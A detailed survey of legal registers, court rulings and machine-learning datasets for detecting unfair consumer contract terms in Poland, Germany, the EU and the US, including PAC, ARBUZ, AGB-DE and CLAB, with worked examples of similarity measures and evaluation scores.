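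Citing the same resolution, a regional court in Łódź described a narrow rule in December 2024, under which an entry binds a judge in an individual dispute if the contested term has the same legal content and the same business used it. Ziętek, who wants the register to have as much force as possible, accepts that an entry against one business doesn't automatically make another's clause unfair, though it does make the unfairness easier to prove.

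Since a reform took effect on 17 April 2016, the president of UOKiK has decided in new cases whether a standard term is abusive, and the court has reviewed those decisions on appeal. UOKiK can fine the business and order it to remove the continuing effects of the term. Each decision protects every consumer who signed the term with that business but, according to UOKiK, has no effect on other businesses. The decisions go into an online database separate from the register. Lawsuits filed before the reform continued under the old rules and kept adding entries to the register.

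### Two answers from the EU's Court of Justice

Under the old system, UOKiK had fined a travel agency, Biuro Podróży Partner, for using terms it considered equivalent to entries in the register, even though the agency had not taken part in the cases behind those entries. A Polish appeal court asked whether EU law allowed such a fine, and the Court of Justice of the European Union answered in *Biuro podróży »Partner«* (2016).

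The Court accepted the Polish system. *Effective judicial protection in unfair terms cases* (2016), a comment written the day after the judgment, describes this as a marked departure from the opinion of the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule. *Skuteczna ochrona konsumentów a gwarancje procesowe przedsiębiorców*, a law article on the case, sets out the conditions of the acceptance. The business must be able to ask a court whether its terms are "materially identical" to the registered ones, and to contest the amount of the fine.

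This compromise only partly answers the objection about the unheard business. The travel agency can't dispute that the registered term was unfair, but it can argue that its own term is different, and the judge can't settle that just by comparing the wording. As Ziętek summarises the judgment, the judge has to consider all the relevant circumstances, above all the effects of the two terms.

Seven years later, the Court extended the idea to an individual dispute, in which two borrowers had sued mBank over a mortgage linked to the Swiss franc. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *mBank (Polish register of unlawful terms)* (2023), national authorities may regard a term as unfair "merely" because its content is equivalent to that of a term in the register. The legal commentary *Alternative terms on performance, average consumers... tune in to CJEU in mBank* (2023) explains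 that this also has conditions. The register must be transparent and up to date, a judge who relies on it must warn the parties, and the business must have a chance to dispute the comparison.

The judgment's other two answers are at least as relevant to what a label can show about preferences. One term of the mortgage contract required the borrowers to repay in Polish zlotys, converted at a rate that mBank set freely. Another let them repay in francs bought anywhere they liked. mBank argued that the conversion term did borrowers no harm because those who disliked its rate could avoid it. The Court held that an unfair term remains unfair even if another term lets the consumer perform the same obligation in a different way.

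According to the commentary, the Court's reason was that a business with such a contract could be counting on consumers' lack of information, inattention or lack of understanding. This is very close to the idea of an exploited error, and much closer than most rulings on unfair terms come. The contract contains a better option, the borrower overlooks it, and the bank keeps the difference. But the Court was describing what a business might hope for, and did not find that these two borrowers had overlooked anything.

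The Court could hardly have made that finding part of the test, because its last answer was that mBank had to explain the essential features and risks of the loan even to a borrower who worked for the bank and had relevant knowledge. UOKiK's *An important judgment of the CJEU on the register of abusive clauses* (2023) concludes more generally that a term can't be unfair to some of the consumers who signed it and fair to others. This is convenient for a corpus, because its compilers can label a text without considering who read it, but the labels then omit the information that would most help a program that infers preferences. A term gets the same label whether the borrower never noticed the option to pay in francs or knew how the bank set its rates and didn't care.

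The ruling is also relevant to the two Dropbox sentences in CLAUDETTE, where a clause requiring lawsuits to be brought in San Francisco is followed by an exception for consumers in countries such as EU member states. A detector that classifies one sentence at a time can correctly ignore the franc option in mBank's contract, since the option doesn't make the conversion term fair. Dropbox's exception seems different because it exempts those consumers automatically. To distinguish the two cases, a detector has to analyze the combined effect of the sentences.

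### Equivalent effects and similar words

Both judgments make "equivalence" the decisive question, and it is tempting to hand that question to a computer, since measuring how similar two texts are is one of the things computers do well. The usual measure is cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and computes

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

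When the numbers are word counts, the result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

In this invented example based on franc mortgages, the first clause is the registered one, and the other two come from contracts under review.

| Clause | Who sets the rate? | Cosine similarity to the registered clause |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments are converted at the rate set by the bank on the due date | The lender | 1.00 |
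| Instalments are converted at the rate set by the central bank on the due date | The central bank | 0.98 |
| Our own exchange table determines how many zlotys you owe each month | The lender | 0.00 |

For the second clause, the dot product is 20 and the lengths of the vectors are $\sqrt{20}$ and $\sqrt{21}$, which gives $20/\sqrt{420} \approx 0.98$. Adding the word "central" means the lender no longer controls the rate, which removes the whole objection to the registered clause, but it hardly changes the score. The third clause gives the lender the same power as the registered clause but scores zero.

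Newer systems replace word counts with embeddings, which are vectors that a language model produces so that texts with related meanings lie close together. An embedding should place the third clause much nearer to the registered one than word counts do. It will probably also keep the second clause very near, because almost everything in it matches the registered clause. The legally relevant difference is who holds a power, which can be a small part of a sentence's meaning.

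A measure applied to the clause alone also cannot show whether the rest of the contract supplies what the clause omits. In April 2025 a Warsaw court relied on entry 5743 in a dispute over a loan. The registered clause was faulty because it stated *when* the bank would determine the exchange rate but not *how*. If one bank explains the method in the next paragraph and another explains it nowhere, identical clauses may have different effects.

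So similar wording is a reasonable way to find clauses worth comparing with the register, but a poor basis for the comparison itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union seems to have had a similar concern about officials relying on wording to make that comparison.

### The end of the register

The 2015 act that introduced the reform also set an end date for the register, whose legal basis lapsed on 17 April 2026, ten years after UOKiK took over the decisions. In a letter of 13 January, UOKiK (2026) said it had seen a case for keeping the register longer and had twice proposed a 20-year extension as an amendment to a deregulation bill. It argued that businesses could use the register to check their own contracts before someone challenged them. Parliament passed the bill in May 2025 without the amendment. According to Ziętek, the ministry responsible for the bill had been unwilling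 to include it, for reasons that nobody made public.

The lapse affects the legal force of the entries as well as their availability. The court in Łódź considered itself bound by earlier judgments against the same bank only until 18 April 2026. The route that the Court of Justice approved in *mBank* also requires an up-to-date register, and a list with no legal basis and no new entries will have trouble meeting that condition. The clauses are as one-sided as before and the judgments behind them still exist, but a data set that describes its labels as "prohibited by entry in the register" now needs to attach a date to that description.

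UOKiK wrote that it aimed to keep the register's contents available to consumers after the change in the law, but did not commit to a form or a period. The register offers no public interface for other software, so copying it has never been as simple as downloading a file. Apify's *Poland UOKiK Abusive Clauses Registry Scraper*, an undated product page, advertises a program that collects the entries from the website.

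The register's other limitation is its age. Every entry, including those UOKiK added years later, comes from a lawsuit filed before 17 April 2016. Businesses have since introduced new terms, and the register can only help with those that resemble the old ones.

### PAC, and how its acceptable clauses got there

A classifier also needs examples of acceptable clauses, which the Polish Abusive Clauses Dataset (PAC) supplies. UOKiK, the Wrocław University of Science and Technology and the software company Netguru collaborated on the data set. Augustyniak, Tagowski and colleagues (2022) published it in *This is the way* as part of a collection of tests for Polish language models. It contains 9,256 texts from more than 700 contracts, with 4,129 texts labelled abusive and 5,127 labelled non-abusive.

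The dataset's description, *PAC*, gives an example from a loan agreement. The clause treats any letter or e-mail the lender sends to the address in the contract as delivered, and requires a borrower who changes address to notify the lender in person. It is labelled "abusive clause", but PAC doesn't record whether the objection is to the presumption of delivery, the requirement to give notice in person, or both. Each record has a text and a binary label, without the case number, business or industry that the register provides.

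The abusive clauses in PAC don't all have the authority of a register entry. Netguru's *Protecting Consumers from Unfair Contractual Terms Using Natural Language Processing* explains that UOKiK supplied examples from its archive, and that its experts kept adding new ones as they read more documents. A clause that an expert marked while reading rests on that expert's opinion, but PAC doesn't distinguish it from a clause that a court condemned.

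The acceptable clauses are the more unusual part. Netguru represented texts as vectors and looked for passages that were very far from the abusive clauses by cosine similarity. Experts at UOKiK then checked the passages that this search had found. A rule of this kind takes a candidate text $x$, compares its embedding $e(x)$ with those of all the known abusive clauses in a set $A$, and accepts it as a candidate only if even the closest is far away:

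$$\max_{a \in A} \; \cos\bigl(e(x), e(a)\bigr) < t$$

The threshold $t$ and the exact form of the rule are illustrative, but any version of the rule has the same consequence. In the example of the three exchange-rate clauses, with word counts as the vectors and a threshold of 0.5, the rule excludes the central bank clause because its similarity is 0.98, even though the clause is acceptable. A sentence with the company's address and registration number passes. So does the clause about "our own exchange table", which is abusive but scores zero. The experts can remove that clause, but they can't restore the central bank clause because they never see it.

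The expert check therefore makes the labels more accurate but doesn't make the examples harder to classify. PAC's acceptable texts are mostly far from borderline, while someone reviewing a real contract spends most of the effort on borderline clauses. Netguru observes that abusive clauses are "often worded almost identically to legal ones", but the search tends to remove such pairs.

If the acceptable texts rarely deal with exchange rates, complaints or liability, a detector can classify many texts correctly just by recognising those subjects. In the extreme case, a program could learn nothing about fairness and simply measure how far a new text is from the abusive clauses in the training set, which is roughly how the acceptable texts were selected. CLAUDETTE's negative examples make such shortcuts much harder to use, because they are all the other sentences in the same contracts, including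 clauses that let *users* delete content at any time.

### What a score of 0.87 means on PAC

The proportions of the two classes vary a good deal between the three parts of PAC. The counts below are calculated from the sizes and percentages in the dataset's description.

| Part | Texts | Abusive | Acceptable | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,284 | 1,946 | 2,338 | 45% |
| Validation | 1,519 | 1,063 | 456 | 70% |
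| Test | 3,453 | 1,120 | 2,333 | 32% |
| Total | 9,256 | 4,129 | 5,127 | 45% |

Netguru reports that the data has two acceptable clauses for every abusive one, to reflect real documents. Only the test part has that ratio. Even there, the share of abusive clauses is about three times the 11% of sentences that CLAUDETTE's lawyers marked, and a detector's precision drops when such clauses are rarer. The validation part, which the researchers used to choose their models' settings, has about two abusive clauses for every acceptable one, and this mismatch with the test part probably lowers the scores.

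Augustyniak and colleagues trained five language models on PAC, five times each. The best was the larger version of HerBERT, a Polish model, with an average macro-F1 of 0.866. Netguru reports a figure of 0.87.

This number isn't comparable with CLAUDETTE's F1 of 0.806. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the abusive texts and one for finding the acceptable texts. The second is usually easier to get right when acceptable texts are the majority. Suppose a detector misses 203 of the 1,120 abusive clauses in the test part and wrongly flags 203 of the 2,333 acceptable ones. Then

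$$F_1^{\text{abusive}} = \frac{917}{1120} \approx 0.82, \qquad F_1^{\text{acceptable}} = \frac{2130}{2333} \approx 0.91$$

and the average is 0.866. The error counts are invented, and other combinations give the same average, but they show how a macro-F1 of 0.87 can go with an F1 of about 0.82 on the clauses a regulator cares about. A program that never flags anything gets 0.40, because its score on the acceptable texts is 0.81 and its score on the abusive ones is zero.

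If the task is as easy as how the acceptable clauses were selected suggests, it's a little surprising that the detectors don't do better. Some abusive clauses in the test part may be unlike anything in the training part. Some labels may be wrong, or depend on parts of the contract that PAC leaves out. A human score would help decide between these explanations, but Augustyniak and colleagues acknowledge having none for any of their data sets. So it's hard to tell whether 0.87 is close to what a lawyer could achieve from the text alone.

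All five models scored between 0.843 and 0.866 on PAC, including a multilingual model that did far worse on several other Polish tasks. On one of these, matching news articles with their summaries, it scored 0.59 and HerBERT scored 0.98. A weaker grasp of Polish therefore seems to make little difference to detecting abusive clauses. This may be because a detector can classify most clauses correctly by recognising their subject matter, though it could also be that the same doubtful labels limit all five models' scores.

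Near copies may push the scores in the other direction. Augustyniak and colleagues kept the existing training, validation and test split, and in describing PAC they mention no step to keep similar clauses in the same part. If UOKiK's archive is as repetitive as the register was in 2014, some test clauses will have near copies in the training set.

PAC is still used, for example as one of the Polish test sets in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025). It is a sensible test of whether a model can separate typical abusive clauses from clearly harmless text. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model can tell a lawful version of a clause from an unlawful one. A better test of that would pair each abusive clause with the closest wording that a UOKiK expert would accept.

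### ARBUZ, the regulator's own detector

UOKiK also has a tool for its daily work, ARBUZ (Polish for "watermelon"), which searches standard contracts for unlawful clauses. UOKiK held a competition for the software in autumn 2021, and OPI PIB, Poland's National Information Processing Institute, won. According to OPI PIB's *Artificial Intelligence detects illegal clauses in agreements*, the project ran from January to December 2022 and cost 1.45 million zlotys.

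UOKiK has used ARBUZ since the beginning of 2023, according to Chambers' *Consumer law AI is reviewing your contract templates online right now*. A crawler first collects contract templates and terms of service from across the internet. ARBUZ then extracts the text, which is harder when businesses publish their terms in different file formats. Trained on the register and other sources, it flags passages that may be abusive for a UOKiK case handler.

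For that step, OPI PIB combines search methods with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A search can quickly compare a passage with thousands of known clauses, but it has the weaknesses of any similarity measure and would retrieve the central bank clause along with the lender's. A transformer can then analyse the promising passages more closely and rank the most suspicious first. ARBUZ can also draft the official documents that UOKiK needs if it takes the matter further.

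A case handler at UOKiK judges whether the flagged passage deserves a case, UOKiK's president decides whether the term is abusive, and the business can appeal to the court. Because people make these decisions, the similarity score doesn't have to serve as a finding of unfairness, and a false alarm only takes up some of an official's reading time. ARBUZ can be useful with much lower precision than a system that acted on its own flags, such as one that treated every flagged acceptance as a consumer's mistake.

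Little evidence shows how much ARBUZ has changed enforcement. In 2025, UOKiK issued 530 consumer protection decisions and imposed 545 million zlotys in fines for abusive clauses and for practices that harm consumers collectively. These totals don't separate cases that began with a flag from the software from those that began with a complaint or an official's own reading. OPI PIB reports that the European Commission is evaluating the system for wider use in the EU, which is a sign of interest but doesn't show its effect on enforcement. The share of ARBUZ's flags that case handlers accept and the number of decisions that started with one would be more informative.

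Those acceptance records would be attractive training data, since each would pair a clause with an official's judgment. Unlike the register, they would include rejected flags, and so would contain acceptable clauses that look abusive, which PAC mostly lacks. But officials would mainly be judging clauses that ARBUZ had flagged. ARBUZ might never flag a new kind of unfair clause that resembles nothing in the register, and anyone who assumed that unflagged clauses were acceptable would then mislabel it. UOKiK could check for this by having its lawyers read a random sample of contracts in full without seeing the flags.

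## AGB-DE: German consumer contracts assessed clause by clause

*AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024) presents 3,764 clauses from 93 German standard-form contracts, including those of online shops, gyms and telephone companies. AGB is the German abbreviation for general terms and conditions. Five lawyers from two consumer organisations went through whole contracts, copied the clauses into a spreadsheet and judged each one valid or potentially void. PAC's developers, by contrast, found most of their acceptable clauses with a similarity search. The lawyers marked 179 of the AGB-DE clauses (4.8%) as potentially void, about two per contract.

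The work cost about 110,000 euros, which is 29 euros per clause, or more than 600 euros for each void clause found. This cost helps explain why such corpora are rare.

A clause in AGB-DE is a section set apart by the contract's formatting, with an average length of three sentences, whereas CLAUDETTE's lawyers labelled single sentences. The larger unit solves part of the Dropbox problem, because a rule and its exception are labelled together if they are in the same clause, though not if they are in different clauses.

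### A forecast of a ruling

Since only a court can declare a clause void, Braun and Matthes asked the lawyers to mark a clause if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it in court. The label is therefore a prediction of how a court would rule. It goes further than a CLAUDETTE label, which marks a clause for a lawyer to review, but it has less authority than an entry in the Polish register, which is based on an actual court ruling.

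The word "could" leaves open how likely success has to be. Suppose a lawyer estimates the probability $p$ that a court would strike out a clause, and marks the clause if $p > t$. The instruction doesn't set $t$, so a cautious lawyer with $t = 0.8$ and a combative one with $t = 0.3$ will disagree about many clauses even if they agree on $p$ for every one.

### Agreement about the contracts, disagreement about the law

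In a first round, one lawyer from each organisation assessed the same small set of clauses, and they agreed on 76% of them. According to Braun and Matthes, the disagreements were all about statutes and court rulings rather than what the contracts meant, often because the law uses a vague standard. The German grey list, for example, covers "unreasonably long payment deadlines", and lawyers can differ on whether 40 days is unreasonable. Legislators often choose vague wording so that the law can keep up with changes such as the move from posted letters to instant transfers.

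The lawyers discussed their differences and added agreed interpretations of the vague provisions to their guidelines. If a case remained doubtful, for example because courts had ruled both ways, they agreed to always take the more consumer-friendly reading.

This rule makes the labels more consistent but changes their meaning. If courts are evenly split, $p$ is about 0.5, and the lawyer must still mark the clause. The label "potentially void" therefore covers both clauses that break an explicit prohibition and clauses that half the judges in Germany might uphold, and AGB-DE has no grades to separate them. The lawyers also work for organisations that defend consumers, which Braun and Matthes acknowledge may tilt the assessments further in consumers' favour. That bias is sensible for an organisation looking for terms to challenge, but treating every label as proof that customers got a bad deal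 would overestimate how often they did.

The 76% agreement is also much less impressive when corrected for chance. If each lawyer marked 15% of the clauses, Cohen's kappa would be only 0.06, compared with 0.871 for CLAUDETTE. The comparison is a little unfair, because CLAUDETTE's annotators had final guidelines and the German lawyers didn't yet. But Braun and Matthes did not report measuring agreement again after the discussion.

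The two lawyers disagreed on 24% of the clauses in the first batch, so they must have marked at least 12% each on average. Only 4.8% of clauses are marked in the finished corpus, even though the rule for doubtful cases should have raised that share. The first batch may have been unusually contentious, or the discussion may have convinced the lawyers that many of their objections would fail.

An earlier project supports the second explanation. For *NLP for Consumer Protection*, Braun and Matthes (2021) had two experts label each of 968 clauses from 24 complete online shop contracts and then resolve their disagreements together. Agreement before that step was again 76%, which implies about 230 disagreements. The experts finally labeled only 73 clauses void, so in at least two thirds of the disagreements, the expert who had considered the clause void must have given way. On clauses the experts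 had selected by hand, agreement was only 64%.

### What the published data leaves out

After the first round, only one lawyer assessed each clause in AGB-DE, because second opinions would have cost too much. No second lawyer could challenge a weak objection or catch a missed one. Users of the corpus therefore can't tell which labels another lawyer would dispute, or estimate how many there are. Wrong labels affect testing as well as training. The test set has 37 void clauses, so each accounts for 2.7 percentage points of recall, and a handful of wrong labels would visibly change a detector's score.

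The lawyers could add comments explaining their decisions, but asked Braun and Matthes not to publish them. One clause marked void replaces any invalid provision with a rule as close as possible to its economic purpose. The likely objection is that the business would keep most of the benefit of an unlawful term, when the statutory rule should apply instead. Without the comments, users of the corpus have to infer this themselves, and a program gets only the text and the label 1. The clause also shows that a void label need not reflect a customer's mistake, since very few people buying shoes have any preference about what replaces an invalid provision.

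The corpus also omits company names, which Braun and Matthes removed because some of the assessments probably wouldn't hold up in court and a false accusation could harm a business. A contract number still links clauses from the same document. But in most cases users can't identify the business that benefited from a clause, as they can with the Polish register, or check whether a court later confirmed the assessment. The two organisations took legal action over the worst clauses they found, but the corpus doesn't include the outcomes.

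The forecasts also go out of date. They reflect the law as it stood between 2021 and 2023, and the public copy of the data dates from 30 May 2024, according to d4br4's *AGBert*, the download page for the best detector.

### Why an earlier detector scored 0.9

The 2021 project reported an accuracy of 0.9, and the best F1 on AGB-DE is 0.54. The two figures differ partly because they are different measures. The detector that scored 0.54 labels 309 of its 345 test clauses correctly, which is also an accuracy of 0.9. A program that never flags a clause would have an accuracy of 0.89 on that test.

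But recall also fell, from 0.91 to 0.57, most likely because of how Braun and Matthes assembled the earlier data. Besides the 24 complete contracts, they used 78 clauses that the consumer organisations had already challenged successfully and 140 that the experts had collected while looking specifically for void ones. As a result, 126 of the 305 payment clauses were void. Some kinds of clause, such as automatic price increases for subscriptions, were void almost every time, so a detector could catch them by recognising the topic, which is easy. In *Clause Topic Classification in German and English Standard Form Contracts*, Braun and Matthes reached an F1 of up to 0.91 on that task, and 0.87 with plain logistic regression.

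In complete contracts, a clause's subject is much less helpful for predicting whether it is void. Only 6% of the 642 payment clauses in AGB-DE are void. A detector has to notice details such as the interest rate. In an example from the 2021 paper, a clause that charges late payers interest at five percentage points above the base rate is valid, but the same clause with "six" is void.

The earlier detector was still useful to its intended users. It missed only four of the 45 void clauses in its test, and experts checked everything it flagged. The project led to ten cease-and-desist orders against companies.

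### The 2024 baseline

Braun and Matthes put 80% of the AGB-DE clauses in a training set and 20% in a test set, with the same mix of topics and verdicts in each. Unlike CLAUDETTE's researchers, they allowed clauses from the same contract to appear in both sets, which should make the test easier.

The AGB-DE paper compares a support vector machine, three language models trained further on the corpus, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which got instructions but no training examples. The three further-trained models are a German version of BERT (an early transformer model), the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa and GerPT2 (a German GPT-2).

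With so few void clauses, a model can do well in training by calling everything valid. To counter this, Braun and Matthes made an error on a void clause count 100 times as much as an error on a valid one. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_i w_{y_i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad w_{\text{void}} = 100, \quad w_{\text{valid}} = 1$$

where $P(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It wasn't enough. On the full data, German BERT reached an F1 of 0.35 and the support vector machine 0.31, while XLM-RoBERTa didn't find a single void clause.

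AGB-DE also tests undersampling, which means discarding some of the common examples. Capping each combination of topic and verdict at 100 clauses kept all the void clauses but removed more than half of the valid ones.

| Detector (trained on the reduced data) | Precision, reduced test | Recall, reduced test | F1, reduced test | F1, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
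| GerPT2 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Support vector machine | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 (no training) | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Flag every clause (calculated) | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The last column is the better guide to real contracts because undersampling also shrank the test set, from 755 clauses to 345, while keeping all 37 void ones. This more than doubled the share of void clauses, which raises precision. On the full test set, the best F1 is GerPT2's 0.40.

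German BERT's recall drops from 0.57 to 0.38 between the two tests. It should stay the same, as it does for the other trained models, because both tests contain the same void clauses. Perhaps the two figures come from different training runs, in which case chance strongly affects the headline score of 0.54.

GPT-3.5 found 34 of the 37 void clauses, far more than any other system, but in the reduced test it also flagged 237 of the 308 valid ones. Its F1 is only slightly higher than a program would get by flagging every clause. Braun and Matthes had asked it whether each clause was "potentially" invalid, which a cautious lawyer could say of almost any clause. They suggest that a better prompt might reduce the false alarms.

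### Sound objections to the wrong clauses

Braun and Matthes had also asked GPT-3.5 to explain each answer. The explanations show which objection the model raised to which clause, though they may not reveal how it reached its answers.

One clause let customers cancel a purchase by registering a return under "My Account". GPT-3.5 flagged it on the grounds that a business must not add hurdles to cancellation. That is correct as a rule of law, but the clause also described other ways to cancel and explicitly made using the account optional.

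Another clause sent disputes to the courts at the seller's place of business "if the customer is a merchant". GPT-3.5's output described the clause as tying *consumers* to a distant court. That would be a problem, as the *Océano* judgment shows, but this clause applies only to merchants. When Braun and Matthes prompted the model to take the role of a merchant's lawyer, its answer was that the clause was probably valid, so the model had the legal rule available.

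A third false alarm concerned the cost of returning goods. GPT-3.5 relied on a rule that Germany abolished in 2014, which generally required businesses to pay for returns after a cancellation. Braun and Matthes attribute the error to old texts in the training data. The model also seems to have misread the clause. Under the excerpt they print, customers bear *no* costs for returning goods, which is harmless under both the old rule and the new one.

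The models made the opposite error on liability clauses, where none of them found more than a quarter of the void ones. The lawyers found these clauses relatively easy to assess, because the German blacklist expressly prohibits excluding liability for negligent injury to life, limb or health. Braun and Matthes suspect that sentence structure is the reason the models did poorly, since a single sentence often contains several exclusions and exceptions to them. The evidence is thin, because the test set has only about four void liability clauses. Still, if the one-quarter limit also applies to GPT-3.5, all three of the void clauses it missed were about liability.

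The lawyers understood the contracts but disagreed about the law, while GPT-3.5 often stated a sound legal rule but applied it to a provision that wasn't in the contract.

### Later results on German contracts

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, a study of how question wording sways language models, Braun (2025) ran five newer models on the full test set. Asked neutrally whether each clause was valid or invalid, GPT-4o found 13 of the 37 void clauses and raised 119 false alarms. Mistral Small found 35, with 557 false alarms. The five models' F1 scores work out at between 0.11 and 0.16, below the support vector machine's 2024 baseline of 0.31.

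That is a poor result, but the test put the models at a disadvantage. They had no training on the corpus, had to answer in one word, and were given no indication that the customer was a consumer, which can affect whether a clause is void. All five date from 2024 or early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models could do with a fuller prompt.

*LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (2025) suggests what such a prompt should contain. Language models improved moderately when given the full text of the relevant legal sources, and much more when given guidelines for examining clauses, which significantly raised recall for void clauses and brought the weighted F1 to 80%. (A weighted F1 also gives credit for recognising valid clauses, so it isn't comparable with the 0.54.) If the same holds for consumer contracts, the comments that AGB-DE's lawyers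 preferred to keep private may help a detector more than the text of the Civil Code.

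## Public databases of regulators' decisions and orders

AGB-DE has no company names, no reasons for its labels and no record of whether the lawyers' objections succeeded. An enforcement decision, a regulator's or court's formal finding or order against a named business, usually has all three. It describes what the business did and cites a rule, and it often sets out the harm to customers, the refund and the fine. A clause label does not cover what happened after the customer signed, so decisions look like better material for finding exploited errors.

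Regulators' decisions are also much harder to turn into data than contract clauses, which can be listed as short texts with labels. Decisions are long documents, and someone has to read each one and record details such as the business, the conduct, the rule and the harm. The disputed clause may take up only two lines, or there may not be one at all.

### A Polish decision, field by field

UOKiK's online database has 530 consumer decisions from 2025. One of the most prominent concerned P4, which runs the Play mobile network. P4 gave customers a discount for taking electronic invoices and paying on time. Customers who paid late lost the discount, so their next bill went up. The following record of the decision is based on the summary in UOKiK's review of the year (UOKiK, 2026).

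| Field | Entry for P4 | Difficulty for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | President of UOKiK | None |
| Business | P4, operator of Play | Customers know the brand, not the company |
| Date | 2025 | The summary gives only the year |
| Conduct | Late payers lost a discount and their next bill rose | Free text, without the wording of any clause |
| Rule | Not in the summary | Needs the full decision |
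| Harm | The money P4 collected because of lost discounts | No total and no number of customers |
| Redress | P4 must refund that money | Depends on each customer's bills |
| Penalty | Nearly 110 million zlotys | A rounded figure |
| Status | Not in the summary | An appeal can change it later |

The status field is easy to forget, but a record that is correct when entered may be wrong two years later if the business appeals. UOKiK describes its decision on PayPal as final but gives no status for its decision on P4. Following decisions through the courts is a large job in itself. *National Judicial Review of EU Law Enforcement*, by Brook and Rodger, describes technical and other barriers to building a multi-country database of court reviews in competition law.

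The conduct and harm fields are the most interesting for learning about preferences. Together they show that P4 gained when customers paid late. Paying late is often a mistake, and someone who forgets a due date by three days probably didn't want to pay more. But another customer may have been short of money that week and chosen to pay late, knowing the cost. The refund order covers both, so the record shows that P4 gained but not which customers paid late by mistake.

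In other decisions from the same year, the customers made no error. T-Mobile customers were charged for subscriptions they had never agreed to, so there was no choice to interpret. Two banks in the Pekao group shortened the mortgage payment breaks that borrowers had requested in writing, and UOKiK fined them a total of nearly 119 million zlotys. A program that assumed every harmed customer had made a mistake would be wrong about both cases.

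Anyone building a corpus of unfair terms from the UOKiK database has to separate decisions about clauses from decisions about conduct, and findings from accusations. In 2025 UOKiK brought charges against Live Nation, a concert promoter, over six clauses, including a ban on bringing luggage to events and compulsory fees for bag storage. These clauses shouldn't be labelled "unfair" unless a decision against them follows.

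Software could do some of this reading, but errors accumulate when it has to fill in many fields. If a program gets each of the nine fields right with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole record right with probability

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

The fields also differ in difficulty, so an extraction system needs a separate score for each one. In an invented example, a program that is right 99% of the time on seven easy fields and 50% of the time on conduct and harm has a respectable average accuracy of 88% but is hardly usable for studying exploited errors.

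### CLAB, a European collection of disputed terms

The European Commission started CLAB, a database of national decisions on unfair terms, immediately after the 1993 directive was adopted, to monitor how member states applied it. According to the Commission's *Report from the Commission on the Implementation of Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (2000), it paid contractors in each country to collect the decisions and fill in standard files, which it checked before adding them to the database. Users could search by type of term, contract, procedure or economic sector, and read each term with a commentary in the original language, French and English.

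Each file covers one disputed term, so one judgment could produce several files. This avoids much of the difficulty of working with long documents, because the contractor had already found each clause and recorded its outcome.

By April 2000 CLAB contained 7,649 cases, the oldest a 1931 judgment of the Icelandic Supreme Court. Court judgments made up 63%, and most of the rest were administrative decisions and settlements. In 76% of cases the outcome was that the term was unfair, and in 21% that it was not. In the remaining 3%, the law on unfair terms did not apply.

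The 21% of terms that survived a challenge, about 1,600 in all, may be the most valuable part of CLAB. The Polish register has no such terms, and the search that found PAC's acceptable clauses tended to exclude them. A detector trained on CLAB would have to learn to distinguish challenged terms that were found unfair from those that were not, which is much closer to the legal question than distinguishing a liability clause from a company's address. It would need recalibrating before use on whole contracts, though, because three quarters of CLAB's terms are unfair, compared with about 5% of the clauses in AGB-DE.

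A detector would also need to know the country and date of each decision. About 3,000 of the decisions predate the directive's deadline at the end of 1994. Default rules differ between countries, and the Commission wrote that harmonisation under the directive was "more apparent than real". Even within one country, a label can change quickly. In 1996 the Austrian Supreme Court upheld a package-holiday term that excluded liability for personal injury caused by minor negligence. A year later, after an amendment to Austrian law, a term excluding liability for a mere mistake was found unfair.

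Some court decisions don't fit a clause label well. The Commission notes that a court may hold that a penalty of 50% of the price is unfair without indicating whether 40%, 20% or 10% would have been acceptable. The decision gives a learning algorithm one example of an unfair penalty but doesn't show how far it is from the threshold. Other terms are unfair because of what they omit, so annotators can't highlight the fault in the text. A court in Lyon, for example, rejected an insurance term that attached no conditions to premium increases.

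CLAB most likely ended for lack of money and users, though this is an inference, not an official explanation. Its funding came entirely from the Community budget, was for five years and ran out in 2000. In the April report, the Commission asked the public whether to continue the updates, share the work with national bodies or charge users, but took no position. In *CLAB Europa*, Micklitz and Radeideh (2005) described the database as still publicly accessible but "largely ignored", with shortcomings in the quality and presentation of its data.

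CLAB dealt with the content of consumer contracts. The Commission later built a separate database on unfair commercial practices, such as misleading advertising and aggressive selling. According to infoDOCKET's *New Online Database Launched by the [European] Commission to Make Legal Data* (2011), it contained national laws, court rulings, administrative decisions and references to legal literature.

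### Two American registries that did not survive

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, tried to make financial companies other than banks, such as payday lenders and debt collectors, supply records for two planned registries. One was for orders against the companies, and the other was for terms in their contracts.

| Date | Registry of orders | Registry of contract terms |
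|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2023 | | CFPB publishes the proposal |
| 8 July 2024 | CFPB publishes the final rule | |
| 16 September 2024 | Rule takes effect | |
| 14 January 2025 | First registration deadline, for some large companies | |
| 11 April 2025 | CFPB announces that enforcing future deadlines is not a priority | |
| 14 May 2025 | CFPB proposes to rescind the rule | |
| 29 October 2025 | CFPB rescinds the rule | CFPB withdraws the proposal |

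The registry of orders was therefore law for just over thirteen months, while the registry of terms never got past the proposal stage.

The CFPB's *Registry of Nonbank Covered Persons Subject to Certain Agency and Court Orders* (2025) rescinded the first registry and describes how it worked. Companies had to report final public orders that government agencies had issued or obtained against them over consumer financial products. Each filing included a copy of the order and listed the agency or court, the order's effective and expiry dates, the laws involved and the case number. These fields suited the CFPB's main purpose, which was to spot repeat offenders across many federal and state agencies. There were no separate fields for the conduct, harm, refund or fine, so anyone who wanted that information would have to extract it from the attached order.

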